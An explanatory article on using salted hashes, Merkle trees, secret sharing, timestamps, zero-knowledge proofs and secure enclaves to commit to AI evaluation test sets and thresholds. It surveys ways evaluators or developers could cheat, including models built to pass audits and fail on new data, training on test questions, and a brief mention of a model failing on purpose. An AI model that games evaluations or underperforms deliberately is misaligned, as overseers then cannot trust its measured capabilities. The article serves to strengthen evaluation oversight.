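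Anyone can download the encrypted file and keep it, so if the key leaks, everyone with a copy can read the whole document. A leaked salt is less harmful because it only lets outsiders test guesses, and guessing won't reveal a long secret test set. A salted hash is therefore safer for biosecurity questions that an evaluator never intends to publish.

Encryption couldn't hide what was already public. The mathematician who wrote the first question had already posted a note on his home page with a very short sketch of the proof. In the mathematicians' own tests, an AI model found the note and cited it as if it contained a complete proof.

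### Why encryption may not bind its author

An encrypted file can be decrypted to more than one plausible message if the key is changed. The clearest example is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose an evaluator encrypts a threshold of 20% with the random key 57. Adding each pair of digits and dropping any carry gives 77, which the evaluator publishes. A reader who is later given the key subtracts 57 in the same way and gets 20. But after seeing the scores, the evaluator can claim that the key was 52, which gives 25 instead. Since every two-digit key is equally plausible, nobody can prove that the evaluator lied. This property hides the threshold even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it also means that the published number doesn't bind the evaluator to any threshold.

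Most modern encryption uses a short key. A stream cipher stretches this key into a long string of random-looking bits and combines them with the message as in a one-time pad. This doesn't bind the author to a short message either. If the evaluator encrypts the two characters "20", decrypting the result with a wrong key gives two roughly random bytes, which will be "25" about once in 65,536 tries. A laptop can find such a key in a fraction of a second.

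If an encrypted document is several pages long, there is almost certainly no key that would decrypt it to a different document the author thought of later. But an author who plans the deception from the start can build a file that decrypts to one document under one key and a different document under another. Many file formats allow sections that the reader's software ignores, so each key can make a different section readable while the software skips whatever is unreadable. The integrity checks in common encryption methods such as AES-GCM don't reliably prevent this. They detect changes by someone who lacks the key, but an author who knows both keys can adjust a small part of the file so that it passes the check under both.

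The remedy is to publish the SHA-256 hash of a random 256-bit key along with the encrypted file. Outsiders can't guess the key from its hash. To release a different key later, the author would have to find a hash collision, and each key decrypts the file to only one result. Publishing a salted hash of the original document would also work.

First Proof doesn't name the cipher used to encrypt its solutions, so readers can't tell from the paper how firmly the encryption bound the authors to them. Abouzaid and colleagues state that the solutions in a later version of the paper are identical to the ones they encrypted on 5 February. Binding mattered less for them than it would for a safety threshold, because other mathematicians can check a proof regardless of when it was written. If an evaluator changed a threshold from 20% to 25%, readers couldn't detect the change from the new number alone.

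Binding still helps show who had a particular proof first. For the tenth question, an AI model found a faster solution than the one supplied by the question's author, Tammy Kolda. With a cipher that didn't bind them, the mathematicians could in principle have replaced her solution with the better one and claimed they'd had it all along. They published her original solution and explained what the model had done better.

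OpenAI (2026) shared its model's attempts at the questions at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February, just after the official solutions came out, and believed that at least five were probably correct. When attempts are published after the solutions, the dates alone can't show that a solver worked independently. A developer can show this by committing to its attempts before the solutions appear.

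### What changed after the first batch

Anyone could take part in First Proof's first batch, and nobody verified how much human help the AI systems had received. For the second, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They gave four AI systems ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June and didn't publish the problems until 10 June. About 30 mathematicians then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

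This order of events removed the main reason to post encrypted answers, because the public no longer had the questions for a week without the solutions. The organisers protected the problems by controlling who saw them. Contributors could discuss their problems with AI systems only through a service that promised not to retain data. Each contributor also preregistered a short statement about how new the argument was, how the proof worked and how difficult the problem had been. These statements make it harder to decide that a problem was easy all along after an AI system has solved it.

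Readers have to trust the organisers about the order of events, although the organisers committed to publishing the code, the systems' solutions and the logs, which would make a false account difficult to sustain. They could have strengthened the evidence with almost no effort by posting a salted hash of the problems, solutions and statements before the first run. They also planned a separate, informal experiment in the same format as February's, in which the public would get two problems on 17 June and the solutions a week later.

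The third batch again used problems with unpublished solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that each of the five AI systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. ProofCouncil solved the most, with nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The organisers released the solutions on 14 October.

Anyone who uses those problems now has to keep the answers from the model by other means. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later test of another system on the same ten problems. The researchers ran the system offline and removed the contributors' preregistered statements from the problem pages, because the statements would have revealed the intended answers.

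## How a salted commitment can still leak

The proof that a secret salt hides a message assumes that every possible salt is equally likely, that the evaluator uses a new one for each commitment, and that outsiders see only the hash. An evaluator can publish a salted hash of the recommended length and still break these assumptions, usually through a small mistake in software or file handling.

### Salts that someone can guess

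CodeHawks' *Weak randomness in commit-reveal scheme could lead to attacker revealing moves*, an entry in a code-review contest, shows the simplest mistake, a guessable salt, in a game of rock-paper-scissors. Each player publishes a hash of a move and a salt, and reveals both after the other player has committed. If a player picks the salt "123", the opponent can hash the three moves with five popular salts, find the match within 15 tries and choose the winning move. The entry suggests getting random numbers from an outside service, Chainlink VRF, but that wouldn't hide the salt if the service posted its numbers publicly.

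A guessable salt is still guessable after it is hashed into a longer one. If an evaluator hashes the phrase "safety2026" and uses the 64-character result as a salt, the salt looks random, but an attacker can guess phrases and hash them the same way. One good GPU can try a billion phrases with each of 101 thresholds in about five seconds.

Ordinary random-number functions can fail in the same way. They calculate their output from a starting number called a seed. If the seed has 32 bits, even a long salt made from it is no stronger than a 32-bit one, which a GPU can find in seconds. If the seed is the clock time in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day has 86,400 salts to try. Researchers often set the seed to a fixed number such as 42 to make an experiment repeatable, which leaves only one salt to try.

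An evaluator should generate the salt with the operating system's secure random generator, for example through Python's `secrets.token_bytes(32)`. They shouldn't ask a chatbot for a random string, because language models are more likely to produce some strings than others, and the company that runs the chatbot, which could be the developer under test, may keep a copy of the conversation.

### One salt for many items

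Suppose an evaluator hashes each answer to 100 four-option questions separately, using the same secret 256-bit salt for all of them. Nobody can guess the salt, but the published list contains only four different strings. An outsider who knows the answers to three questions, one each with the answer A, B and C, can match each string to its letter and read the whole answer key.

Including the question number in each hash makes the strings different, but when the evaluator opens one question, everyone learns the shared salt and can recover the other 99 answers with at most 396 hashes. Reusing the salt for next year's threshold creates the same problem as soon as the evaluator opens this year's.

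Engineers have dealt with this problem in digital identity documents. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a format called SD-JWT, in which the issuer signs a list of salted hashes, one for each field of the document. The holder can then prove a date of birth by releasing that field and its salt, without showing an address. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, approved the format as a Proposed Standard in November 2025 after public review.

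The standard requires a new, independently chosen salt for each field and recommends that each salt contain at least 128 random bits. Fett and colleagues explain that an outsider must be unable to learn or guess an unrevealed salt even after seeing others. They also require new salts when an issuer makes several copies of one document, because repeated salts would let people link the copies. An evaluator who corrects an answer key should likewise use new salts for every answer. If the evaluator reused the old salts, the unchanged answers would keep their hashes and outsiders could see which answers had changed.

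Implementers also need to avoid copying salts from the documentation, because anyone can look them up. One sample salt in the standard, "2GLC42sKQveCfGfryNRN9w", is long enough, but it is published with a first name in one example and a whole address in another.

### Opening part of a test set

An evaluator who wants to reveal questions in stages can publish a hash for each one, or combine them into a single published value with a *Merkle tree*. Suppose a test has four answers, a₁ to a₄. The evaluator hashes each answer to get four leaves, hashes the leaves in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

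L₁ = H(a₁), L₂ = H(a₂), L₃ = H(a₃), L₄ = H(a₄)

N₁₂ = H(L₁, L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃, L₄)

root = H(N₁₂, N₃₄)

The evaluator publishes only the root. To open the first answer later, they release a₁, L₂ and N₃₄. A reader hashes a₁ to get L₁, combines it with L₂ to get N₁₂, combines that with N₃₄ and checks that the result equals the root.

But L₂ is a plain hash of the second answer. If each question has four options, an attacker who sees the first answer opened can recover the other three, finding a₂ in at most four guesses and then a₃ and a₄ by trying all 16 pairs against N₃₄.

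In a tree with 128 leaves, opening one answer releases seven hashes, which cover groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 other answers. A group of 16 four-option answers has about 4.3 billion possible combinations, which one GPU can try in under a second, so an attacker can recover the five smallest groups, 31 answers in total, almost immediately. Trying every combination for the group of 32 would take ten thousand GPUs about two days, but an attacker who starts from a good model's answers would need far less computation. An answer key that was too long to guess from a single hash can therefore be guessed in pieces after its first partial opening.

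Some trees reveal even more. *Egalitarian computing* (2016) uses one to check a computation whose data need not stay secret. The tree pairs data blocks without hashing each one first, so a prover who opens block 5 of 8 also releases block 6. An evaluator who copied this layout for an answer key would have to publish the answer to question 6 in plain text to reveal the answer to question 5.

The fix is to put a secret salt in every leaf. *Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2025) describes such a tree, which it calls a hiding Merkle tree, where each item's position, value and random salt are hashed together. *BLS-MT-ZKP* (2024), a design for digital credentials, also recommends a different salt for each value.

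Leaves and inner nodes also need different labels. Without these labels, a dishonest author could present the two hashes that make up N₁₂ as if they were the text of an item, and the check would still succeed. *PrivaDE* (2025) prevents this by starting the input to each hash with a tag for "leaf" or "node". Its leaves contain the item's number but no salt, so an evaluator using that format would have to add a salt.

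### Deriving the salts from one seed

An evaluator with many questions may prefer to store one secret seed and calculate each salt from it, for example by hashing the seed with the question number. The evaluator can then release the salt for question 1 without revealing anything useful about the seed or the other salts. But if the evaluator releases the seed, anyone can calculate every salt and test guesses at every answer.

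An evaluator who wants to reveal nearly all the salts without listing them one by one can use a tree of seeds. The main seed produces two seeds, one for each half of the test, each of those produces two more, and so on until there is one for each question. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which uses such a tree to erase parts of an AI agent's memory, defines the left-hand seed as the SHA-256 hash of 0 followed by the seed above, and the right-hand seed as the hash of 1 followed by the same seed.

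*MIRA* (Aragon, Bidoux and colleagues, 2023), a digital signature design, gives an example with four seeds in which the second must stay hidden. The signer releases the first seed and the seed above the third and fourth. Anyone can then calculate the third and fourth, but calculating the second would require the seed above it, which the signer has kept. Asecuritysite's *Signature Redaction (Johnson-Merkle)* demonstrates the use of two trees together on a signed sentence with one word removed. The program derives secret values down one tree and builds the hashes up the other.

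Revealing all but one of the salts in a tree of 128 takes seven seeds instead of 127 separate salts. That saves less than 4 kilobytes, which is hardly worth the trouble, but with a million questions, 20 seeds would replace about 32 megabytes of salts.

Designers should not try to improve on the simple recipe. *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (2026) describes a signature scheme that used a tree of mathematically related seeds. An attacker could recover the secret signing key from the values released in a single signature. Mixing a salt into the start of the tree changed the numbers in the attacker's equations but didn't stop the attack.

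Derived salts also arguably conflict with SD-JWT's rule that each salt be independent. If the hash function works as intended, nobody without the seed can tell derived salts from independent ones, but a leaked seed exposes every item, while a leaked independent salt exposes only one. An evaluator with a hundred questions can simply store independent 256-bit salts, which take up 3,200 bytes in total.

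### Messages that fit one hash in two ways

An ambiguous format can break binding even when nobody can guess the salt. Suppose an evaluator hashes the threshold followed directly by the salt. The threshold "2" with the salt "0xyz" and the threshold "20" with the salt "xyz" both produce "20xyz", so the evaluator can open the same commitment as 2% or 20% without finding a hash collision.

This can happen with a random salt too. Suppose the threshold is "2" and the salt is 64 hexadecimal characters, the first of which is 5. The evaluator could later claim that the threshold was 25% and the salt had 63 characters. Ten of the 16 hexadecimal characters are decimal digits, so this would work about five times in eight.

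PyCryptodome's *TupleHash128* documentation gives a similar example from banking. A program authorises a payment of 100 to joe by hashing "deposit100joe". A thief registers an account called "000joe" and gets authorisation to pay it 100, but the hashed text, "deposit100000joe", also authorises a payment of 100,000 to joe. Amazon made the same kind of mistake when it joined names and values without separators in the first version of its system for signing cloud service requests. *Security Evaluation on Amazon Web Services’* discusses the attack, which Colin Percival found.

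The easiest repair is to put the salt first and fix its length at 32 bytes, so that everything after the 32nd byte is the message. If a message has several parts of varying length, the evaluator can put each part's length in front of it. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* standardises TupleHash, which does this automatically, so the pair "abc" and "d" gives a different hash from "ab" and "cd". The evaluator has to publish the format with the commitment, since someone who can choose the format afterwards can choose how to split the text.

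Readers also need the exact bytes of the original file. If a text editor added an invisible line break at the end, an honest opening would fail. PRML and Anthropic's ledger avoid this by converting every record to a standard form before hashing. SD-JWT, by Fett and colleagues, uses a simpler method in which the issuer hashes one encoded string and gives the holder that same string to pass on. This avoids mismatches when text such as the name "Möbius" has several equivalent encodings.

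The message should also specify what the number means, because "20" could later be read as 20 tasks or 20%. Li and Shen (2025) make a similar recommendation for proving that someone has copied an AI model in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*. The owner checks 128 hidden marks in the suspect model and counts it as a match if at least 94 agree. Li and Shen advise making a timestamped commitment to a standard encoding that includes this threshold, because an owner who could choose the threshold after seeing the count could accuse almost anyone.

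### Clues outside the hash

The length of a hidden message can reveal what it says even when the hash doesn't. *Short Redactable Signatures for Strings using Random Trees* (Chang, Lim and Xu, 2009) gives the example of a blacked-out decision that reads either "Approved" or "Not Approved", where the length of the gap shows which one it is. An evaluator who posts an encrypted backup or lists file sizes should therefore pad all the records to the same size.

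Even a gap of unknown length can reveal information. Samelin et al. (2012) use a hospital with two wards to show how a visible trace of a removed item can reveal what the item was. In a test set, the gaps between opened questions show which positions the evaluator has held back. If the questions are in the same order as in the test run, a developer that logged them knows which ones the evaluator plans to use again. Shuffling the questions before building the tree hides which ones these are. SD-JWT also requires issuers to hide the original order of a document's fields, for example by sorting the hashes.

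The number of hashes can also reveal information. If an evaluator adds a separate biosecurity threshold only for models that did well in an early trial, an extra hash reveals the trial's result. In such cases, Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no field. However, a dishonest evaluator could pass off unopened thresholds as decoys. An evaluator can dispel that suspicion by opening its decoys at the end to show that they contain only random numbers.

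Results can reveal a threshold even if the hash leaks nothing. Suppose an evaluator uses one hidden threshold for several models and announces that a model scoring 18% did not trigger it but a model scoring 22% did. If the threshold is a whole number, it must be 19, 20, 21 or 22, and most people would guess 20. The evaluator should either withhold the verdicts until every model has run or reveal the threshold with the first verdict and choose a new one for the next model.

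The timing of commitments is harder to disguise, but publishing them on a fixed schedule helps. In an online discussion about AI companies publishing hashes of their agents' activity logs, one participant worried that the number of hashes would show how much work the agents were doing. Dips at night or at weekends might also show how closely human staff were involved. Another participant proposed publishing one commitment to the whole log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. The company could later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular entry was in the log and that nobody had deleted or edited earlier ones.

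At that rate a company would publish about 1.7 million hashes a day, or 55 megabytes. An evaluator could get the same benefit by publishing one hash every Monday and committing to random bytes in weeks when it has nothing new. The schedule hides a commitment's date only to within a week, and it fails if the evaluator announces when a test starts.

### Losing the salt

If the evaluator loses a 256-bit salt, nobody can open the commitment. Even if the evaluator remembers that the threshold was 20%, proving it would require finding the salt by brute force, which is as infeasible for them as for an attacker. An evaluator who regrets a threshold could also falsely claim to have lost the salt, and readers couldn't tell.

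Backing up the salt makes it less likely to be lost but gives thieves more places to find it. Secret sharing can reduce both risks by dividing the salt into pieces, called shares, and giving them to different people. In the simplest version, as Aragon and colleagues describe it, all the shares add up to the secret and every holder has to take part in recovering it. Losing one share therefore means losing the salt.

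Shamir's method lets the evaluator choose how many shares are needed to recover a secret. To share the number 57 among three trustees so that any two can recover it, the evaluator picks a random number, say 20, and calculates 57 + 20x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The evaluator keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by a prime, here 101, so the shares are 77, 97 and 16. The first two trustees can see that their shares differ by 20, and subtract 20 from 77 to get 57. A trustee who has only 77 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret would give that share for some random number. For a real salt, the evaluator would use a prime larger than 2^256.

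If the salt is split among five trustees so that any three can recover it, the evaluator can lose two shares and still recover the salt, while an attacker who steals two cannot. If a trustee submits a false share, the resulting salt will not reproduce the published hash, and the others can try a different group of three. Trustees who have the message can also open the commitment if the evaluator refuses to. For a safety threshold, they hardly need the message, because anyone with the salt can find the number in at most 101 guesses. The trustees should therefore be independent of the developer.

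### A complete procedure

Suppose an evaluator has 100 secret biology questions with four options each, and will call for safeguards if a model answers at least 60% correctly. They plan to publish 20 questions after the run and keep the other 80 for later models. The following procedure uses a tree with 128 leaves, numbered 0 to 127.

1. **Write the records.** The evaluator shuffles the questions and saves each one with its answer in a separate file. Another file names the test, states the threshold in a full sentence and lists the 20 questions for publication. An outsider's best hope at this stage is to steal the files, which a hash can't prevent.

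2. **Generate the salts.** The operating system's secure generator produces 128 independent salts of 32 bytes each. An attacker can't guess them, but may look for copies in program logs, shared notebooks or chat histories, so the program should write them only to a protected file.

3. **Build the tree.** The threshold record goes in position 0, the questions in positions 1 to 100, and the word "empty" in the other 27. With ‖ meaning "followed by", the format is

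   leaf = SHA-256(0 ‖ position ‖ salt ‖ record)

   node = SHA-256(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

   where 0, 1 and the position each take one byte. A dishonest evaluator could hide a second threshold in one of the spare leaves and open whichever suited the result. The published format should therefore say that only position 0 counts.

4. **Make backups.** The evaluator encrypts the records and salts together, stores copies in several places and splits the encryption key among five trustees, any three of whom can recover it. They then restore one copy and check that it gives the same root. Someone who bribes two trustees gets nothing, but someone who bribes three and finds a copy can read the whole test.

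5. **Publish the root.** The evaluator posts the root, the format and the planned opening date, and has an outside registry record them. Outsiders can try all 101 thresholds, but they would also need the salt and the hashes in the rest of the tree. A person with a stolen copy of the questions can't confirm that it is genuine unless the salts leaked too.

6. **Run the test.** The developer may log the questions and work out most of the answers, but it can't use the root to check the doubtful ones. The evaluator says nothing about passing or failing yet.

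7. **Open the threshold.** The evaluator publishes the score, the threshold record, its salt and the seven hashes that connect it to the root. One of the seven is the leaf for question 1. The developer may have seen that question and can try its four answers, but without the salt it can't tell which one matches.

8. **Open the 20 questions.** The evaluator releases these records and their salts in one batch, with the neighbouring hashes that readers need. By the formula that Aragon and colleagues give, 20 leaves out of 128 need at most 53 such hashes. The other 80 questions keep their own secret salts, so attackers can't test guesses at them.

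9. **Verify the opening.** A reader gets the root from the registry, not from the evaluator's current website, and checks that each salt is exactly 32 bytes long. The reader then hashes each record in the published format and works up the tree, using the position to decide which hash goes on the left at each step. The final result must equal the root. To pass this check with a threshold of 50%, the evaluator would have needed a hash collision.

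10. **Protect what remains.** The 80 unopened salts need as much protection as the answers. If they leaked, a developer that had logged the questions and knew the file format could recover all 80 answers with at most 320 guesses. When the evaluator retires the test, they can release the remaining records and salts so that readers can check the whole tree.

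## What a sound commitment does not prove about an evaluation

A perfectly hiding and binding commitment proves that its author had a certain file when they made it, but it doesn't show whether there were other files, whether the evaluator used this one in the test, or whether the score is right.

### Committing to several thresholds at once

Suppose an evaluator publishes three hashes, for thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, each with its own secret salt, and the model scores 18%. The evaluator can open the 10% commitment to call for safeguards or the 20% commitment to clear the model, and either opening passes every check. Without salts, an outsider could guess all three thresholds and expose the trick. With secret salts, the outsider sees only three random-looking strings that might belong to three unrelated tests.

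A numbered public log makes the trick easier to notice. Each entry names its evaluation in plain text beside the hash, such as "threshold for the July hacking test". Under the log's rules, only one entry counts for each evaluation, and the evaluator must open every entry by a stated date. Outsiders can then see that entries 14, 15 and 16 all concern the July test, or that the evaluator never opened two of them. Anthropic's ledger has a similar safeguard, since the company never removes a hash. An evaluator could still use different names for the same test or publish the spare hashes somewhere else. Giving the developer the entry number before the first run prevents this, unless the developer is colluding with the evaluator.

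No log can force an author to open a commitment. Trustees who hold shares of the salt can open it instead, but without them the only remedy is to attach a consequence to leaving it unopened. If an unopened threshold counts as a failed test, an evaluator who dislikes the developer can fail a model by withholding the opening. If it makes the test void, a developer that tests its own model can hide a bad result. The rule should therefore depend on who controls the opening. An unopened threshold should fail the test if the developer controls the opening, but void it if an outside evaluator does, and the void test should stay on the evaluator's public record.

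### What a date proves

An outside timestamping service can vouch for a commitment's date by signing the hash together with the time it arrived. *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, a draft design aimed partly at benchmark authors, calls its server a "timestamped receipt printer". The benchmark author keeps the signed receipt, which anyone can verify even after the server has shut down.

A dishonest service could sign a false time. Each of the draft's receipts includes the next value from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new unpredictable number at fixed intervals. The value proves only that the server made the receipt after the beacon published it. Old values stay public, so a dishonest server could put last month's date and beacon value on a new receipt. The beacon value therefore doesn't support the draft's claim that its receipts limit backdating to about three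 seconds. The draft also tells authors to send each commitment to several independent servers, which is better protection.

A transparency log makes backdating detectable. Its operator adds each new hash to a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root, with a proof that the new tree only extends the old one. Anyone who kept last month's root can tell if the operator later inserts an entry among the older ones or removes one. Web browsers rely on such logs to help catch wrongly issued website certificates. The operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

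Neither a timestamp nor a log proves that testing began after the commitment. An evaluator could test a model privately in March, see a score of 18%, commit to a threshold of 20% in April and announce a fresh run in May, and every published date would be true. To show that the official run was new, the evaluator could put a beacon value published after the commitment into each prompt and have the developer sign the replies, but this would not rule out the private run in March. The best protection is for the developer to withhold access to the model until the commitment is in the log.

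### Whether the evaluator ran the committed test

An evaluator can commit to 500 questions and then run only the 300 easiest, or run all 500 five times and report the best score. The committed file should also state the number of runs, the model version, the settings and the marking rules. Readers can then compare the report with the committed plan, but they still have to trust the evaluator's account of how the evaluation was run.

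The hash also doesn't show that the developer had never seen the questions, which an earlier run through its servers may have exposed. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say this risk is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and not on the fully held-out one. They also warn that a developer could swap the model between the test and the release, and suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about it. If the identifier were a salted hash of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the developer couldn't later attach it to a different model.

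Opening the whole test set would let readers inspect the questions, rerun the model on them and check the scoring, but the set could no longer serve as a secret test.

### Opening a random sample

A compromise is to open a few questions that the evaluator didn't choose. In the commit-reveal draft's example, an author commits to 500 test cases and agrees to open 10% of them. The server waits for the next value from a public randomness beacon, uses it to shuffle the list and selects the first 50. Anyone can repeat the shuffle. The draft supports drand, which several organisations run jointly and which publishes a value every three seconds, and NIST's beacon, which publishes one every minute. The draft uses plain SHA-256 hashes of the items, so an author with guessable items has to put a secret salt inside each file.

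If the sample is drawn right after the evaluator commits to the questions, the evaluator will know before the test which 50 questions readers are going to check, and could mark the other 450 dishonestly. It is better for the evaluator to commit to the questions, run the test, commit to the mark for each question, and only then draw the sample, using a beacon value whose publication time the evaluator named in advance.

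Suppose the evaluator has raised the score by five percentage points by marking 25 wrong answers as right. A random sample of 50 includes at least one of them with probability

1 − C(475, 50) / C(500, 50) ≈ 93%.

If only five marks are false, the probability falls to 41%. To check the marks, readers also need the model's real answers, ideally signed by the developer.

An author can also repeat the draw. If ten of the 500 questions are embarrassingly bad, a sample of 50 misses all ten about 35% of the time, so an author who keeps making new commitments would get such a sample in about three tries on average. For this reason, the draft's receipts include the number of commitments signed with the same key in the past hour and month. New keys are easy to create, so the count helps only if readers know which key belongs to the evaluator.

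Sampling uses up the test slowly. If each evaluation opens 50 new questions, a set of 500 lasts for ten evaluations. Even a sample of biosecurity questions may be too dangerous to publish, in which case the evaluator would have to show it to a reviewer in confidence.

### Proving a score without publishing the questions

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a zero-knowledge scheme in which the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and attaches to each output a proof that a model with that hash produced it. A further proof can combine the results into a score while keeping the individual answers private.

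Generating the proofs took too much time and storage to be practical for language models. Proving one token from a toy model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would have taken more than three days, although the proofs could run in parallel. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

Later systems are much faster. zkLLM, also from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a run of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, a 500-question test with sequences of this length would take about 13 hours and cost $32. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge,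 and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. As Solberg describes it, FlashProve can handle a 400.7-billion-parameter model and processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU.

These proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is hard to prove exactly. In one test, Sable's version had the same most likely next token as the original model 86% of the time. The scores may still be close, since Solberg found differences of at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard benchmarks for two of the models.

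Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that companies don't serve these whole-number versions to customers, and reports that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as reading the same text normally. Song's alternative checks random pieces of the real computation, but at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. The check is good enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it can't certify a multiple-choice score, because changing one token can change the answer.

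Tests of AI agents are even harder to verify. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the language model's computation, so a provider could still invent the results of the tools the model uses. Hacking tests depend heavily on these results.

A proof of this kind could include the evaluator's commitment. It would show that the questions match the published hash and that the score is correct, without revealing the questions to the public. But the developer sees all of the questions, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof.

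### Certified models that fail on new questions

A dishonest developer who sees the evaluation questions before committing to a model can build one that does well on the evaluation and badly on other data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines nine published schemes for certifying a private model's accuracy, fairness or privacy with cryptography. Six were at least partly open to this kind of manipulation, often because nothing made the developer commit to a model before seeing the audit data. In the paper's experiments, a model could be certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data and score below 30% on new data of the same kind. Standard statistical tests failed to detect the manipulation.

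The cryptography worked as designed, and the proofs correctly showed how the model performed on the audit data. But the designers had assumed that the model would perform similarly on other data. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and Luck and colleagues call their evidence on neural networks preliminary. Still, developers can also train a language model on test questions, and an evaluator's commitment to the test set does not prevent this.

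The remedy is a second commitment, in which the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws random test questions. The developer then proves the result for the committed model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for language models. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

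Luck and colleagues also calculate how many questions the auditor needs. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a safety margin. The auditor passes the model if its measured error rate on n questions is at most t + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, this probability is less than one in a thousand, so a pass shows that the true error rate is within four points of the limit. Using 40,000 questions narrows this to two points. By the same formula, a 500-question test can only show that the error rate is within about 17 points of the limit. The formula is cautious, but many safety tests have fewer than 500 questions. The auditor also needs new questions for the next model, because the developer has now seen the current ones.

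### Testing inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can keep the questions from the developer even while the model answers them. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a leading company's private model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either evaluators had to show the developer their prompts or the developer had to hand over its weights. A 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only a public model and public questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

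The method uses an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The chip signs a hash of all the software in the enclave, and both sides check that the hash matches the software they expect. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each over an encrypted connection. OpenMined's program PySyft runs the test only after both sides have approved the code. It then releases the results to whichever side they agreed on, and the enclave shuts down.

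The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and on a private set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 article by NVIDIA's engineers. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Their report gives no scores, because the aim was to show that the method works.

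The guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the evaluator. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, and its services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI, the research institute that ran the AILuminate test, knew about this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get the same hash. The chips sit in Google's data centres, and NVIDIA's own description of their protection excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes. The pilot's setup makes casual logging of the questions much harder, but a determined developer that owns the hardware would still have some ways to get at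 them.

An evaluator could combine this method with a commitment. The approved code would hash the uploaded questions with their salt, compare the result with the published hash, and report whether they match, along with the score. A match would show that the model answered the committed set. For outsiders to trust the score on the same basis, marking also has to happen inside the enclave. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff marked the answers themselves.

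### A trusted third party or an agreed plan

A trusted third party can do much of the same work without all this machinery. A respected auditor can read the questions, watch the test, inspect the developer's access records and check the marks, all in confidence. The auditor can also notice that a question is badly written or that a model seems to be failing on purpose, which no hash or proof will reveal. MLCommons, the industry group behind AILuminate, already works roughly this way. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the group keeps 12,000 private prompts per language for its official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice.

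The parties can also agree on a written plan before testing. NIST (2024) set out a 20-page plan for the pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks of AI applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. If the evaluator and the developer each keep a signed copy of a plan, neither can quietly change the threshold, and they don't need a salt. This is essentially the assurance firm's objection to PRML, and it is a good one when only the two parties need convincing.

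The weakness is that both parties may want the same change. A developer wants its model to pass, and an auditor who depends on developers for work may be willing to help. The developer also has to know the threshold to sign the plan, which is a problem if the developer can influence the score. An auditor who chooses the threshold alone can keep it secret, but then nobody else has a copy.

A salted commitment to the plan, registered with an outside service before testing, deals with both problems and takes almost no effort. If the auditor and the developer later agree to move the threshold, the plan they publish will no longer match the hash.
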